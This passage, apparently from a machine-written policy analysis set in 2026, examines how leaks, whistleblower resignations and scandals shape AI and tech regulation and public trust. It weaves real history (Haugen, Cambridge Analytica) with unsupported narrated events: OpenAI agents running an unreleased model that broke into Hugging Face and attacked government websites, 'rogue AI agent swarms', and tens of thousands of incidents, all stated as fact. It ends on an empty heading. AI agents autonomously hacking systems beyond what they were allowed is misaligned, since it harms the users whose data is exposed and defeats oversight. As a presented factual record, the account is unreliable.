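Congress was working on AI before either the break-in or the resignations. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released their draft in early June. The version Obernolte introduced on 23 July already included independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

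Coxon's posts sped up the political response for about a week. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credits the warnings from employees with reviving several older proposals. But when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for federal AI evaluations, they cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. Schiff referred to both the week's warnings and rogue agents in an essay on 13 September. The warnings seem to have prompted lawmakers to act that week on the specific problems raised by the incidents.

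The cause of the Accord is harder to identify. Trump dismissed the danger six days after Coxon resigned, then signed the commitments 15 days later. The reports of OpenAI's agents attacking government websites and the company's pause in training came between those two events. This timing suggests that the incidents led to the Accord, but Amodei and other executives had also been asking for regulation, and voluntary commitments suited Trump because he didn't want a new law.

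The June draft in the House would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but none of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act also added limits on the growth of AI capabilities. Coxon and Amodei had both warned in September about AI systems improving themselves, which the Hugging Face attack did not involve, so their warnings probably influenced this provision more than the attack did. The second Axios report can't have prompted the bill, because the bill's sponsors had released an outline five days before the report.

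The December bills also followed an election that Democrats won, which gave ambitious sponsors more reason to publish them. Only California's lawsuit is clearly a response to the break-in. The other two are based on executives' public statements, and the subscribers object to the talk of slowing down rather than to the danger.

### Is the response proportionate?

The undisputed harm so far is modest. Agents broke into computer systems and exposed some users' images, but nobody has reported a death. Outside audits and incident reports cost little compared with that harm, so the Accord is easily worth its cost. Its weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company can break its promises without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act would make more of these measures compulsory, and it would be a proportionate response even if the break-in were the only harm.

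Other measures address the July attack less well. The agents were running an unreleased model, so the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not have stopped them. Senator John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" that companies would control, which is inexpensive but useful only if someone notices the problem in time. The SAFE AI Act addresses the attack better because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in this field.

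Only a much larger danger can justify limits on the growth of capabilities or the halt that the nonprofits demanded. In a world of about 8 billion people, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Hubinger estimates the chance at 1 in 10, which is 1,000 times higher. Almost any precaution seems worthwhile at those odds, but they are judgments that nobody can verify, and a halt would also delay medical and scientific advances. Taking a small step and waiting for better evidence, the usual advice for an uncertain harm, works badly if the first clear proof is a disaster. The power to stop a particular model, subject to court review, is a reasonable compromise, and the September negotiators were discussing such a power. Without a text, nobody could tell whether their version was well designed.

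California's suit is narrow, and a court will test its claims. The state could also obtain through discovery the internal records that did not come out when Coxon resigned. The subscribers' suit might instead discourage disclosure, because a win would give executives a legal reason to keep their doubts about safety to themselves.

People who thought the reaction that autumn was a panic had some good arguments. The person who caused the most alarm had worked at Anthropic for a few weeks, and the most worrying numbers were a personal guess and an anonymous count that combined failed attempts with successful ones. Some people at OpenAI thought the Hugging Face attack was a one-off and that better controls would prevent another. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned Congress not to "smother American innovation".

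A coalition of advocacy groups made the opposite case in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The groups cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and argued that companies can't set their own safety rules. They asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. Unlike Instagram's critics in 2021, they could cite a central incident that the company involved had confirmed and an outside body had investigated.

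The charge of panic applies more to some of the September headlines than to the policy response. More than four months after the break-in, Congress had passed none of the three frontier bills, and the main federal response was a voluntary agreement that gave companies until the end of the year to hire auditors. The case that basic oversight was overdue is therefore stronger, and it would hold even if Coxon had never posted. The case for slowing or stopping development depends much more on what insiders believe, and in the autumn of 2026 they had given the public very little evidence for checking those beliefs.

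## Whether leaks cause new laws or only speed them up

Congress was already working on AI when Jacob Coxon resigned, and much of the law that people credit to the Facebook Files was also under way before that leak. The European Union and Britain had published their bills before Haugen's documents appeared in September 2021. The United States began its main bill after the leak and has taken far longer over it. A leak can still have the smaller effect of making an existing bill stricter or helping it pass sooner.

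### What turns a scandal into a law

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon included crises, disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland proposed a stricter test in 1998. The event must be sudden and uncommon, and it must cause harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at the same time. The Facebook Files would probably not pass this test, since Instagram's users live all over the world. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops the conditions about place and timing so that corporate scandals count too.

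Public anger alone doesn't produce a law. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who have studied corporate scandals for about a decade, said that a scandal creates an opportunity for reform, but someone then has to get a law passed.

A leak is more likely to lead to a law if one is already drafted. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how closely big technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. The European Parliament was then amending a privacy bill, the General Data Protection Regulation, and lobbyists had been filling it with exceptions. Culpepper says that the leak turned the bill into the toughest privacy law in the world. The Obama administration was still discussing ideas for a law when the leak came. By the time it had a bill, officials were trying to repair relations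 with the technology companies, and the proposal failed. The comparison is useful because the same leak reached both places, but the US government was also one of the culprits, which gave it a reason to avoid the subject.

A bill also needs a persistent sponsor. Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was organising a ballot measure on privacy when a scandal broke in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gained access to data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. State legislators expected his measure to pass, so they enacted a privacy law themselves, which they could amend later. When companies tried to weaken it, Mactaggart put a stricter version to the voters in 2020, with a rule that later amendments could only strengthen it. About 56% voted in favour.

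A clear culprit makes a technical subject easier to follow. In 2010 a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin subpoenaed emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and found employees discussing a "shitty deal" that the bank had sold to its clients. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings made the bank and its chief executive the face of finance. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. Culpepper says they disliked it as much as before but gave way within days because they did not want to defend Goldman on television. Levin got the emails by subpoena, so embarrassing internal papers can help advance a bill without a leak.

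A clear culprit doesn't always lead the public to agree on what to demand, though. Americans of both parties agreed that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning media blamed weak regulation while right-leaning media blamed his character, and the public never settled on a shared demand.

Reporters revealed in 2015 that scientists at the oil company Exxon had modelled global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. In a later experiment, reading about this made British, French and German people and American Democrats want more climate regulation, but it did not have this effect on Republicans. According to the British magazine Prospect, Culpepper and Lee's explanation is that Americans are unusually certain they already understand the climate issue.

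### Two bills from before the leak and one from after it

Laws on children's online safety should be easier to pass than laws on climate change, because both American parties want to act on it. The table compares the dates of the three main measures with September 2021.

| Measure | First published text | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020, nine months before the leak | October 2022 |
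| UK Online Safety Act | May 2021, four months before | October 2023 |
| US Kids Online Safety Act | February 2022, five months after | Still before Congress in August 2026 |

Haugen could not have inspired the first two bills, but she could have changed them. Her evidence most directly supports giving outside researchers access to platforms' data, because the public had needed a leak to see Facebook's studies. However, the European Commission's December 2020 proposal already required the largest platforms to share data with approved academics. The final law extended this access to some non-profit research bodies outside universities. Haugen addressed the European Parliament in November 2021, while members were still amending the bill, so she may have helped widen access. An amendment whose sponsor cited her documents, or one that matched a request only she had made, would be stronger evidence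 of her influence.

In Britain, the draft bill only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data, and the final Act did much the same. Haugen is more likely to have influenced a change to the penalties. Under the draft, executives whose companies withheld information from Ofcom would have faced no criminal liability for at least two years after the law passed. The bill that ministers put to Parliament in March 2022 cut the delay to two months. Haugen had testified in October 2021 to the parliamentary committee examining the draft, and her main charge was that Facebook had hidden what it knew. The committee heard many other witnesses, so the link is plausible but unproven.

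People disagree about which scandal deserves credit for these laws. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative lists both among Haugen's effects. Culpepper told Grossmann that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, used the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke three years before Haugen came forward, to push the Digital Services Act through. The dates support Culpepper's account of where the proposal came from, but they can't show that the earlier scandal produced it. For both laws, the evidence supports only a weak version of the view that leaks let the law catch up. Legislators were already catching up, and Haugen's leak may have made them a little stricter.

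The American bill is the most closely linked to the leak but has achieved the least. Its main sponsors are Richard Blumenthal, who led the hearing at which Haugen testified, and Marsha Blackburn. Their first version would have given researchers studying harm to minors access to platforms' data. The Senate passed a later version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to start again.

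In late June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own bill and sent it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That version would require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The same package would make AI companies offer family accounts that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

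Lack of public support was not the obstacle. Two weeks after Haugen's Senate testimony, Morning Consult's *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021) reported that 77% of American adults favoured stronger protections for children on social media. On a question more directly related to the leak, 68% wanted a law making Facebook disclose its internal research. The poll has no figures from before the leak, so it can't show how many people Haugen persuaded.

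*Big Tech whistleblowing* (Olesen, 2026) suggests that reform is also slow because unclear legal definitions of wrongdoing limit what a whistleblower in this industry can achieve. Facebook's research described harms that no American statute clearly required the company to prevent, and the dispute over the duty of care is about whether to create that obligation. By August 2026, Congress had been arguing over the bill for four and a half years. This delay supports the view that disclosure alone changes little and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leak rushed Congress into legislating.

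### From the leak to the jury

State attorneys general moved faster than Congress. In November 2021, two months after the *Journal*'s series, a group of them announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. They alleged that the company had designed its apps to keep young people hooked and misled the public about the dangers. Meta settled with the states in August 2026 for at least $12 billion.

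The leak probably contributed more to this than to any of the three bills. The investigation began soon after the leak and concerned the same subject. As with the tobacco settlement, a leak gave the states an idea of what to look for, and investigators could demand papers that Haugen had never copied. But 44 attorneys general had already written to Facebook in May 2021, urging it to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Some of them might have investigated the company without the leak, perhaps a year or two later.

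Juries began to hear claims from individual users in 2026. The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for such complex problems. Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the company's platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

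On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It had deliberated for more than 40 hours (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026), and the plaintiff's lawyers told MLex that the jurors had split ten to two. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70% of each award, a total of $4.2 million, and Google for the remaining $1.8 million (Fox Business, *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The verdict was one of two in two days in which juries ordered millions in damages over claims of addiction and endangerment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026).

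A payment of this size was negligible for both companies, but thousands of similar suits were pending. If 2,000 other plaintiffs won as much as Kaley did, the total would be $12 billion. Meta may have settled with the states that summer more because of that prospect than because of a five-year-old leak.

The executives' papers shown in court also dealt with what managers were trying to do, which matters more in a negligence case than the slide about one in three teenage girls, which recorded only the girls' own opinions. A plaintiff can demand such papers in discovery whether or not anyone has leaked them. The jury also found against YouTube, which had had no leak on the scale of the Facebook Files. The verdict therefore fits the view that serious consequences come from courts. The leak's supporters can still answer that it encouraged the wave of lawsuits in which YouTube became a defendant.

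### Do stories about scandals change what people want?

Experiments can measure how news coverage affects the public, which is one step between a leak and a law. Culpepper and colleagues surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in March 2023. When invited back ten days later, 72% returned, leaving 3,986 people, or about 1,000 per country. The researchers randomly assigned them to read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal or a neutral one about an ordinary company such as Office Depot. They then asked everyone four questions about regulating technology companies and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

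The scandal article increased support for regulation in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. It increased the issue's personal importance to people by more, 0.44 points on average. The effect on support was about the same on the political left and right. Among people who read the article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% for centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% for progressives. These before-and-after figures are less reliable than the comparison with the neutral article, because answering the same questions twice can change people's answers.

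Anger seems to explain most of the effect. The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulation. The product is about 0.23 points, nearly all of the average effect. But the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so something else about the article could have increased both anger and support. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which might have annoyed readers as much as the scandal itself.

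An earlier and larger experiment used stories about banks. Culpepper, Jung and Lee, in *Banklash*, recruited 27,673 people in six countries in early 2020, and about 17,500 of them took part in the first round of experiments. Some read one of five versions of a real bank scandal from their own country, while a control group read about a company that was not a bank. Each version raised support for financial regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A version built around a victim did no better than a plain account, though Lee had expected victims' stories to be more persuasive.

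The results were less consistent within individual countries. The first round showed clear effects in Australia, France, Germany and the United States. A second round later that year, with different banks, showed clear effects in Australia, France and Britain. The average effect fell to 0.06 points, and Switzerland showed no clear effect in either round. Scandal stories seem to make people want more regulation, but the shift is small and depends on the scandal and the country.

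Neither article reports how long the effect lasted, but other research suggests that such effects can last for weeks. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a study in which people who read a news story in favour of regulating hog farms were 24.1 percentage points more supportive than people who read one against it. Three weeks later the gap was 25.2 points. In another study it cites, the effect of rude political debate on trust was no longer statistically significant after about a month. Even the Digital Services Act took 13 months to become law after the Facebook Files. If public anger fades within a few months, it can help a nearly finished bill much more than one not yet written.

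These experiments fit both the view that exposure helps the law catch up and the view that it causes excessive alarm. People wanted more regulation after reading about misconduct, but no experiment varied the strength of the evidence of harm. A better test would use the Facebook slide. One group would read only its title, and another would also learn whom the figure covered and how few girls had answered. If both groups wanted equally strict laws, that would support the critics who think leaks cause more alarm than the evidence justifies.

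### Causing a law or bringing it forward

Whether a leak seems to have caused a law can depend on how much time has passed. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing each year, and a leak doubles this to 40%. After two years, the bill has a 64% chance of having passed with the leak and 36% without it, so the leak looks decisive. After ten years, the chances are 99% and 89%, so the law looks likely to have passed anyway. The leak still cuts the average wait from five years to two and a half, which matters a lot if the product is hurting people in the meantime.

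A comparison of two European Union laws gives no sign that the Facebook Files greatly sped up online safety legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, the online safety law, on the same day as the Digital Markets Act, a competition law on which Haugen's documents had little bearing. The EU adopted the competition law about a month before the safety law, whereas the safety law might have been expected to finish first if the leak had sped it up a great deal. This is a rough check based on one pair of laws, and the safety law might have fallen further behind without Haugen.

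Laws that follow a scandal can also be hasty or short-lived. Culpepper and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who considers it an iron law that the United States regulates finance quickly, and with too little information, after scandals and crises. Culpepper accepts that governments tend to overcorrect and that companies then gradually weaken the rules. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had its own crisis in 2023. Lee concedes that the average effect of all corporate scandals on policy might not be large, or even positive. He and Culpepper wrote their book mainly to learn from the exceptions.

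A convincing study would start from industries instead of famous scandals. Researchers could list industries that faced similar complaints, injuries and pending bills at the same date, then follow those with and without a leak for ten years. Social media and online games would make a reasonable pair, since both attract children and worry parents. Researchers would need to record when each bill passed, which clauses changed and how many investigations began. They would also have to allow for laws that cover both industries, because a leak from Facebook could tighten the rules for a games company that had no leak.

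## Whether leaks reduce public trust, and trust in whom

A scandal can make people want stricter rules, as the experiments with newspaper articles found, but wanting rules is different from distrusting a company. Someone may also distrust one company and think well of its industry, or distrust both and have no more faith in the officials who would regulate them. Anyone who claims that a leak reduced trust therefore has to say in whom. These attitudes diverged in American opinion on AI in September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI.

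### Facebook's reputation in 2021

Piacenza (2021), in *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America*, examined the polling firm Morning Consult's data on Americans' views of Facebook two days after Haugen testified to the Senate. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company rose from 18% before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018 to 35% by October 2021. Its net rating, the favourable share minus the unfavourable, had halved since October 2016, from 40 points to 20. Piacenza attributes the decline to a long run of scandals rather than to any single one.

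That decline makes the leak's effect hard to see. Unfavourable views had been growing by about 0.4 points a month. Even if the leak had tripled that rate, it would have added less than one point in the three weeks after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Many people had also heard little about Haugen. The day before her testimony, a technical fault took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline. Two-thirds of adults told Morning Consult they had heard "a lot" or "some" about the outage, while roughly half had heard that much about her allegations. A leak can directly change only the minds of people who hear about it. If half the country hears about a leak and one in ten of those people turns against the company, its unfavourable rating rises by just five points.

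Instagram's rating had not changed, even though the most famous documents were about Instagram. Piacenza warns that it was too early to be sure. Many people may also not have connected the two brands, since the headlines were mostly about Facebook. The scandal also did not spread to advertisers. The largest group of respondents said that learning a company advertised on the platform would not change their opinion of it, and about as many said it would improve their opinion as said it would worsen it.

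People's habits changed less than their opinions. About half of Americans with a Facebook account still opened it every day. Daily use among the youngest adults had fallen from 44% in December 2017 to 38%, but most of that period came before the leak. People may keep using a service they distrust because their friends are on it, so the number of users is a poor measure of trust.

Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports a steep fall in confidence over a longer period. The survey asked Americans about a range of institutions in June and July 2018 and again between July and October 2021. Of the 5,400 people in the first round, 2,370 also answered the second. Respondents rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Average ratings for Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by between 13% and 18%, more than for any other institution. Facebook was the third least trusted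 institution in 2018, and by 2021 it was the least trusted of the institutions included in both rounds.

The leak can explain little of this. The second round began about two months before the *Journal* published its series, so some people had answered before the leak was public. Confidence in Amazon and Google also fell a lot without a comparable leak, and confidence in every institution in the survey fell. Republicans' confidence in the three companies dropped over 50% more than Democrats' did, although Haugen's evidence about children had appealed to politicians of both parties. Some conservatives believed that Facebook censored them, which may be part of the reason.

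Comparing people interviewed for the same survey before mid-September 2021 with those interviewed afterwards could give a rough estimate of the leak's effect. The two groups might also differ for other reasons, because people who answer a survey early are often unlike those who need several reminders. Brookings treats the whole round as a single result.

### Trust in the whistleblower

Facebook's defenders could also try to make people distrust Haugen. Conservative commentators pointed to her donations to Democrats and her ties to Democratic political operatives. Berezin, in *Regulating Facebook*, describes an experiment that tested whether this worked. The message-testing company Grow Progress ran it in November 2021 with Strategic Victory Fund, a progressive political group, to find messages that would increase support for regulation. The write-up calls the attacks on Haugen conspiracy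 theories.

A preliminary survey of 782 people found that 44% wanted heavier regulation of Facebook and 41% did not, with almost no difference between the parties. For the experiment, researchers then randomly assigned 1,199 adults to six groups. One group saw only an unrelated message. The other five read a passage that called Haugen "a partisan activist" and urged Congress to reject her proposals. Four of these five groups then read a reply in favour of regulation, and the fifth read something unrelated.

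The attack alone lowered support for regulation by 10 points. It had no real effect on Joe Biden's voters, but support among Donald Trump's voters fell by 20 points. Two of the replies eliminated that drop. One quoted a Republican senator, and the other argued that Facebook had no respect for the law.

These estimates are imprecise. Each group had about 200 people, so the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 80 people in each group had voted for Trump, the margin of error for Trump voters would be about 15 points. The passage also combined the attack on Haugen with an argument against regulation, and some readers may have responded only to the argument. Berezin concludes that the attack's effect was not durable, but participants read the replies right after the attack. The experiment shows that a reply can cancel the attack, but it did not test how long the effect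 would last without a reply.

Even with those limits, the result suggests that people judge a leak partly by who released it, especially when they can't check the claims themselves. Attacks on a source's motives, like those on Jacob Coxon in 2026, therefore threaten the credibility of a resignation without documents more than that of a leaked contract the company has confirmed.

### Opinion of AI before September 2026

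Young Americans already distrusted the people running AI companies before Coxon resigned. In August 2026, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked about 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, 70% Elon Musk and 71% Mark Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. About three in four did not trust Dario Amodei, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

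Amodei's result is surprising, because he has warned about AI's dangers more than most executives. But he is less famous than Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg, and some young people may have said they didn't trust him because they didn't know who he was.

Worry about AI had been growing for years. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The News International, more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. People seem to distinguish the technology from the companies, though. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself.

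### What the autumn polls found

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's posts. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports the Reuters/Ipsos results, and The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* reports CNN's. Labow describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Subject of the question | Result | Earlier result on the same question |
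|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | 36% negative in August |
| CNN, released 24 September | Feelings about AI's rapid growth | About 75% more fearful than hopeful | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Not reported |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | AI's effect on one's daily life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | "Little changed" since March |
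| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot | Not reported |

Only two of these results include an earlier figure or a statement about change. Quinnipiac's comparison covers six months that included the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. If those events had greatly changed how people expected AI to affect them, the result should have changed too. It barely did, but the question was about daily life, and someone can fear that AI will one day escape human control while finding it useful at work.

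The public's fears also differed from the insiders' warnings. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On 16 September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of this. Without results from before the resignation, neither figure shows how many people Coxon persuaded.

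Comparing different polls can suggest a false trend. Pew's figure in August was a little over half and CNN's in September was about three-quarters, but they asked different questions. Pew asked about AI in daily life, while CNN asked about its rapid growth, which sounds more threatening. The choice of answers matters too. Half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure about AI's impact or didn't answer, compared with 13% who gave no opinion on Quinnipiac's question. This could explain much of the gap between 39% and 53%.

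The poll results are more consistent on whether AI development should slow down. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although respondents were optimistic about scientific advances.

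These polls are a poor test of document leaks. Most of the September news came from a resignation that involved no documents and from voluntary statements by the companies or their executives. Axios published its first report on tens of thousands of incidents on 26 September, after the Reuters/Ipsos poll had finished and while AP-NORC was still interviewing.

### Why a three-point change proves little

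The Reuters/Ipsos poll is the only one with figures from just before and just after Coxon's resignation. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between the two is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven.

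Each poll would need roughly 4,000 people, about three times as many as Reuters/Ipsos had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point change.

Even a larger poll couldn't show what caused the change. Between the two polls, Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger echoed his warning, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. In Lange's poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the slowdown. Candidates in the November elections were also arguing about data centres, which had angered people living near them. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so the August figure may already have included its effect.

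Frequent polling would narrow down the causes. If the negative share had jumped on 9 September and then stayed level, Coxon would be the obvious explanation. A rise after 12 September would point to Amodei and the other executives. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) suits this purpose because it asks directly about the leaders of major AI companies, but YouGov asked it on 13 November, too late for a comparison with the summer. To measure the effect of the next leak, pollsters would have to start asking before it happens and keep the wording the same.

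### When people already expect the worst

The changes may have been small partly because the bad news didn't surprise anyone. In *Political probity increases trust in government*, Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020) tested how Americans react to learning that officials are honest or corrupt. In two experiments, with 643 and 1,324 people, one group read an opinion article, supposedly by a former prosecutor, saying that political corruption was rampant. A second group read an article attributed to the same author, saying that corruption only seemed rampant and that most officials were honest. A third group read about two celebrities.

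The article about honest officials raised trust in government by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, which are large effects for a single article. The article about corruption had almost no effect in either experiment.

One explanation is that trust was already close to the bottom of the scale. More than 80% of the people who read about celebrities gave negative answers to all four questions about politicians, which left many of them little room to go lower. But when Martin and colleagues corrected for this statistically, they got similar results. The other explanation is that people change their minds more when news contradicts what they believe.

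Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a company hides bad findings, and a leak appears that would be twice as likely if it did. Their estimate should rise only to about 95%, while someone who started at 50% should move to about 67%. Equally strong evidence against hiding, such as a clean report from an outside auditor, would lower the first person's estimate from 90% to about 82%, a bigger change than the leak produced.

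The same reasoning may apply to AI companies, since only about a quarter of Americans trusted their leaders in September. A leak might do little further damage to the companies' reputation, while proof of honesty might help them more than they expect. The analogy is imperfect because the experiments took place in 2014 and concerned politicians. Participants also read general claims about corruption instead of documents from a particular scandal.

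In a third experiment, Martin and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads between institutions. They had 584 people read about honesty or corruption in American professional football, and neither version had a detectable effect on trust in government. Football and government have little in common, so this result doesn't rule out distrust spreading from one technology company to another.

How a company responds to a leak can also affect trust. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Kim and three colleagues published experiments in which participants judged a job applicant who either apologised for an alleged past failure or denied it. An apology restored more trust when the alleged failure was one of competence, but a denial worked better when it was one of honesty, perhaps because people forgive a mistake more easily than a lie. When evidence of guilt came out afterwards, applicants who had apologised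 kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

This last result matters most for companies, because more documents often follow a leak. Altman, apologizing for OpenAI's exit agreements, presented the problem as carelessness rather than deceit, and Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s account of its Instagram research. Later documents weakened both replies. The experiments involved a job applicant rather than a corporation, and nobody has run the same test with either company's statements. Still, the experiments suggest that denial is unwise for a company that knows its files contain proof.

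### Distrust of officials and support for rules

People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust the government more. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

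Even so, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want the government to do this while doubting the officials now in charge of it. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may also have drawn support from respondents who would have been less keen on standards written by politicians. None of these polls measured trust in a particular regulator, so they can't show whether the September events changed people's confidence in the officials who would enforce a law.

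Opinion about AI was also less divided by party than opinion on many other subjects. About three-quarters of Democrats and just over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The experiment on Haugen suggests that such agreement can be fragile. Support for regulating Facebook had been equally bipartisan until participants read that she was a Democratic activist.

### Was lower trust a mistake?

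Losing trust in a company is a mistake only if the company deserved that trust. People who concluded in 2021 that Facebook would not volunteer bad news about its products were right, since it had told the Senate nothing about Project Mercury. But many probably reached that conclusion for a poor reason, because they mistakenly thought the one-in-three figure covered all teenage girls.

Haugen's leak gave nobody a reason to think worse of Amazon or Google. The public lost confidence in both companies for reasons largely unrelated to the leak, and some of those reasons, such as worries about privacy, may have been sound.

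The polls don't show that the September events reduced trust in AI companies. People already distrusted them, and OpenAI's exit agreements alone had justified some of that distrust. In October, the leak of Anthropic's draft bill gave people a reason to doubt Anthropic too. Outsiders are right not to accept such companies' assurances about unreleased models without evidence.

General distrust can discourage candour, though. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves, but managers have one less reason to publish bad results if most people distrust every executive whatever the company publishes. People are also wrong to extend that distrust to findings that outsiders have checked, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

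Supporting independent standards, as 86% of respondents did in September, is sensible even for people who don't know exactly how far to trust Altman or Amodei. An inspector who can examine a model and its test records makes the public less dependent on what the company's leaders say, and an honest company loses little from the inspection.

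## What happened when other industries disclosed bad findings themselves

Managers who expect bad news to bring only lawsuits and disbelief have little reason to publish it. American hospitals long feared this response to medical errors, yet some began telling patients what had gone wrong and offering them compensation. Pilots report their own mistakes to a government agency, drug companies must post the results of their trials, and chemical manufacturers must tell the government about serious dangers they discover. These are all examples of self-disclosure, in which an organisation or its staff reveal an unfavourable finding before somebody else does.

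### Hospitals that admit their errors

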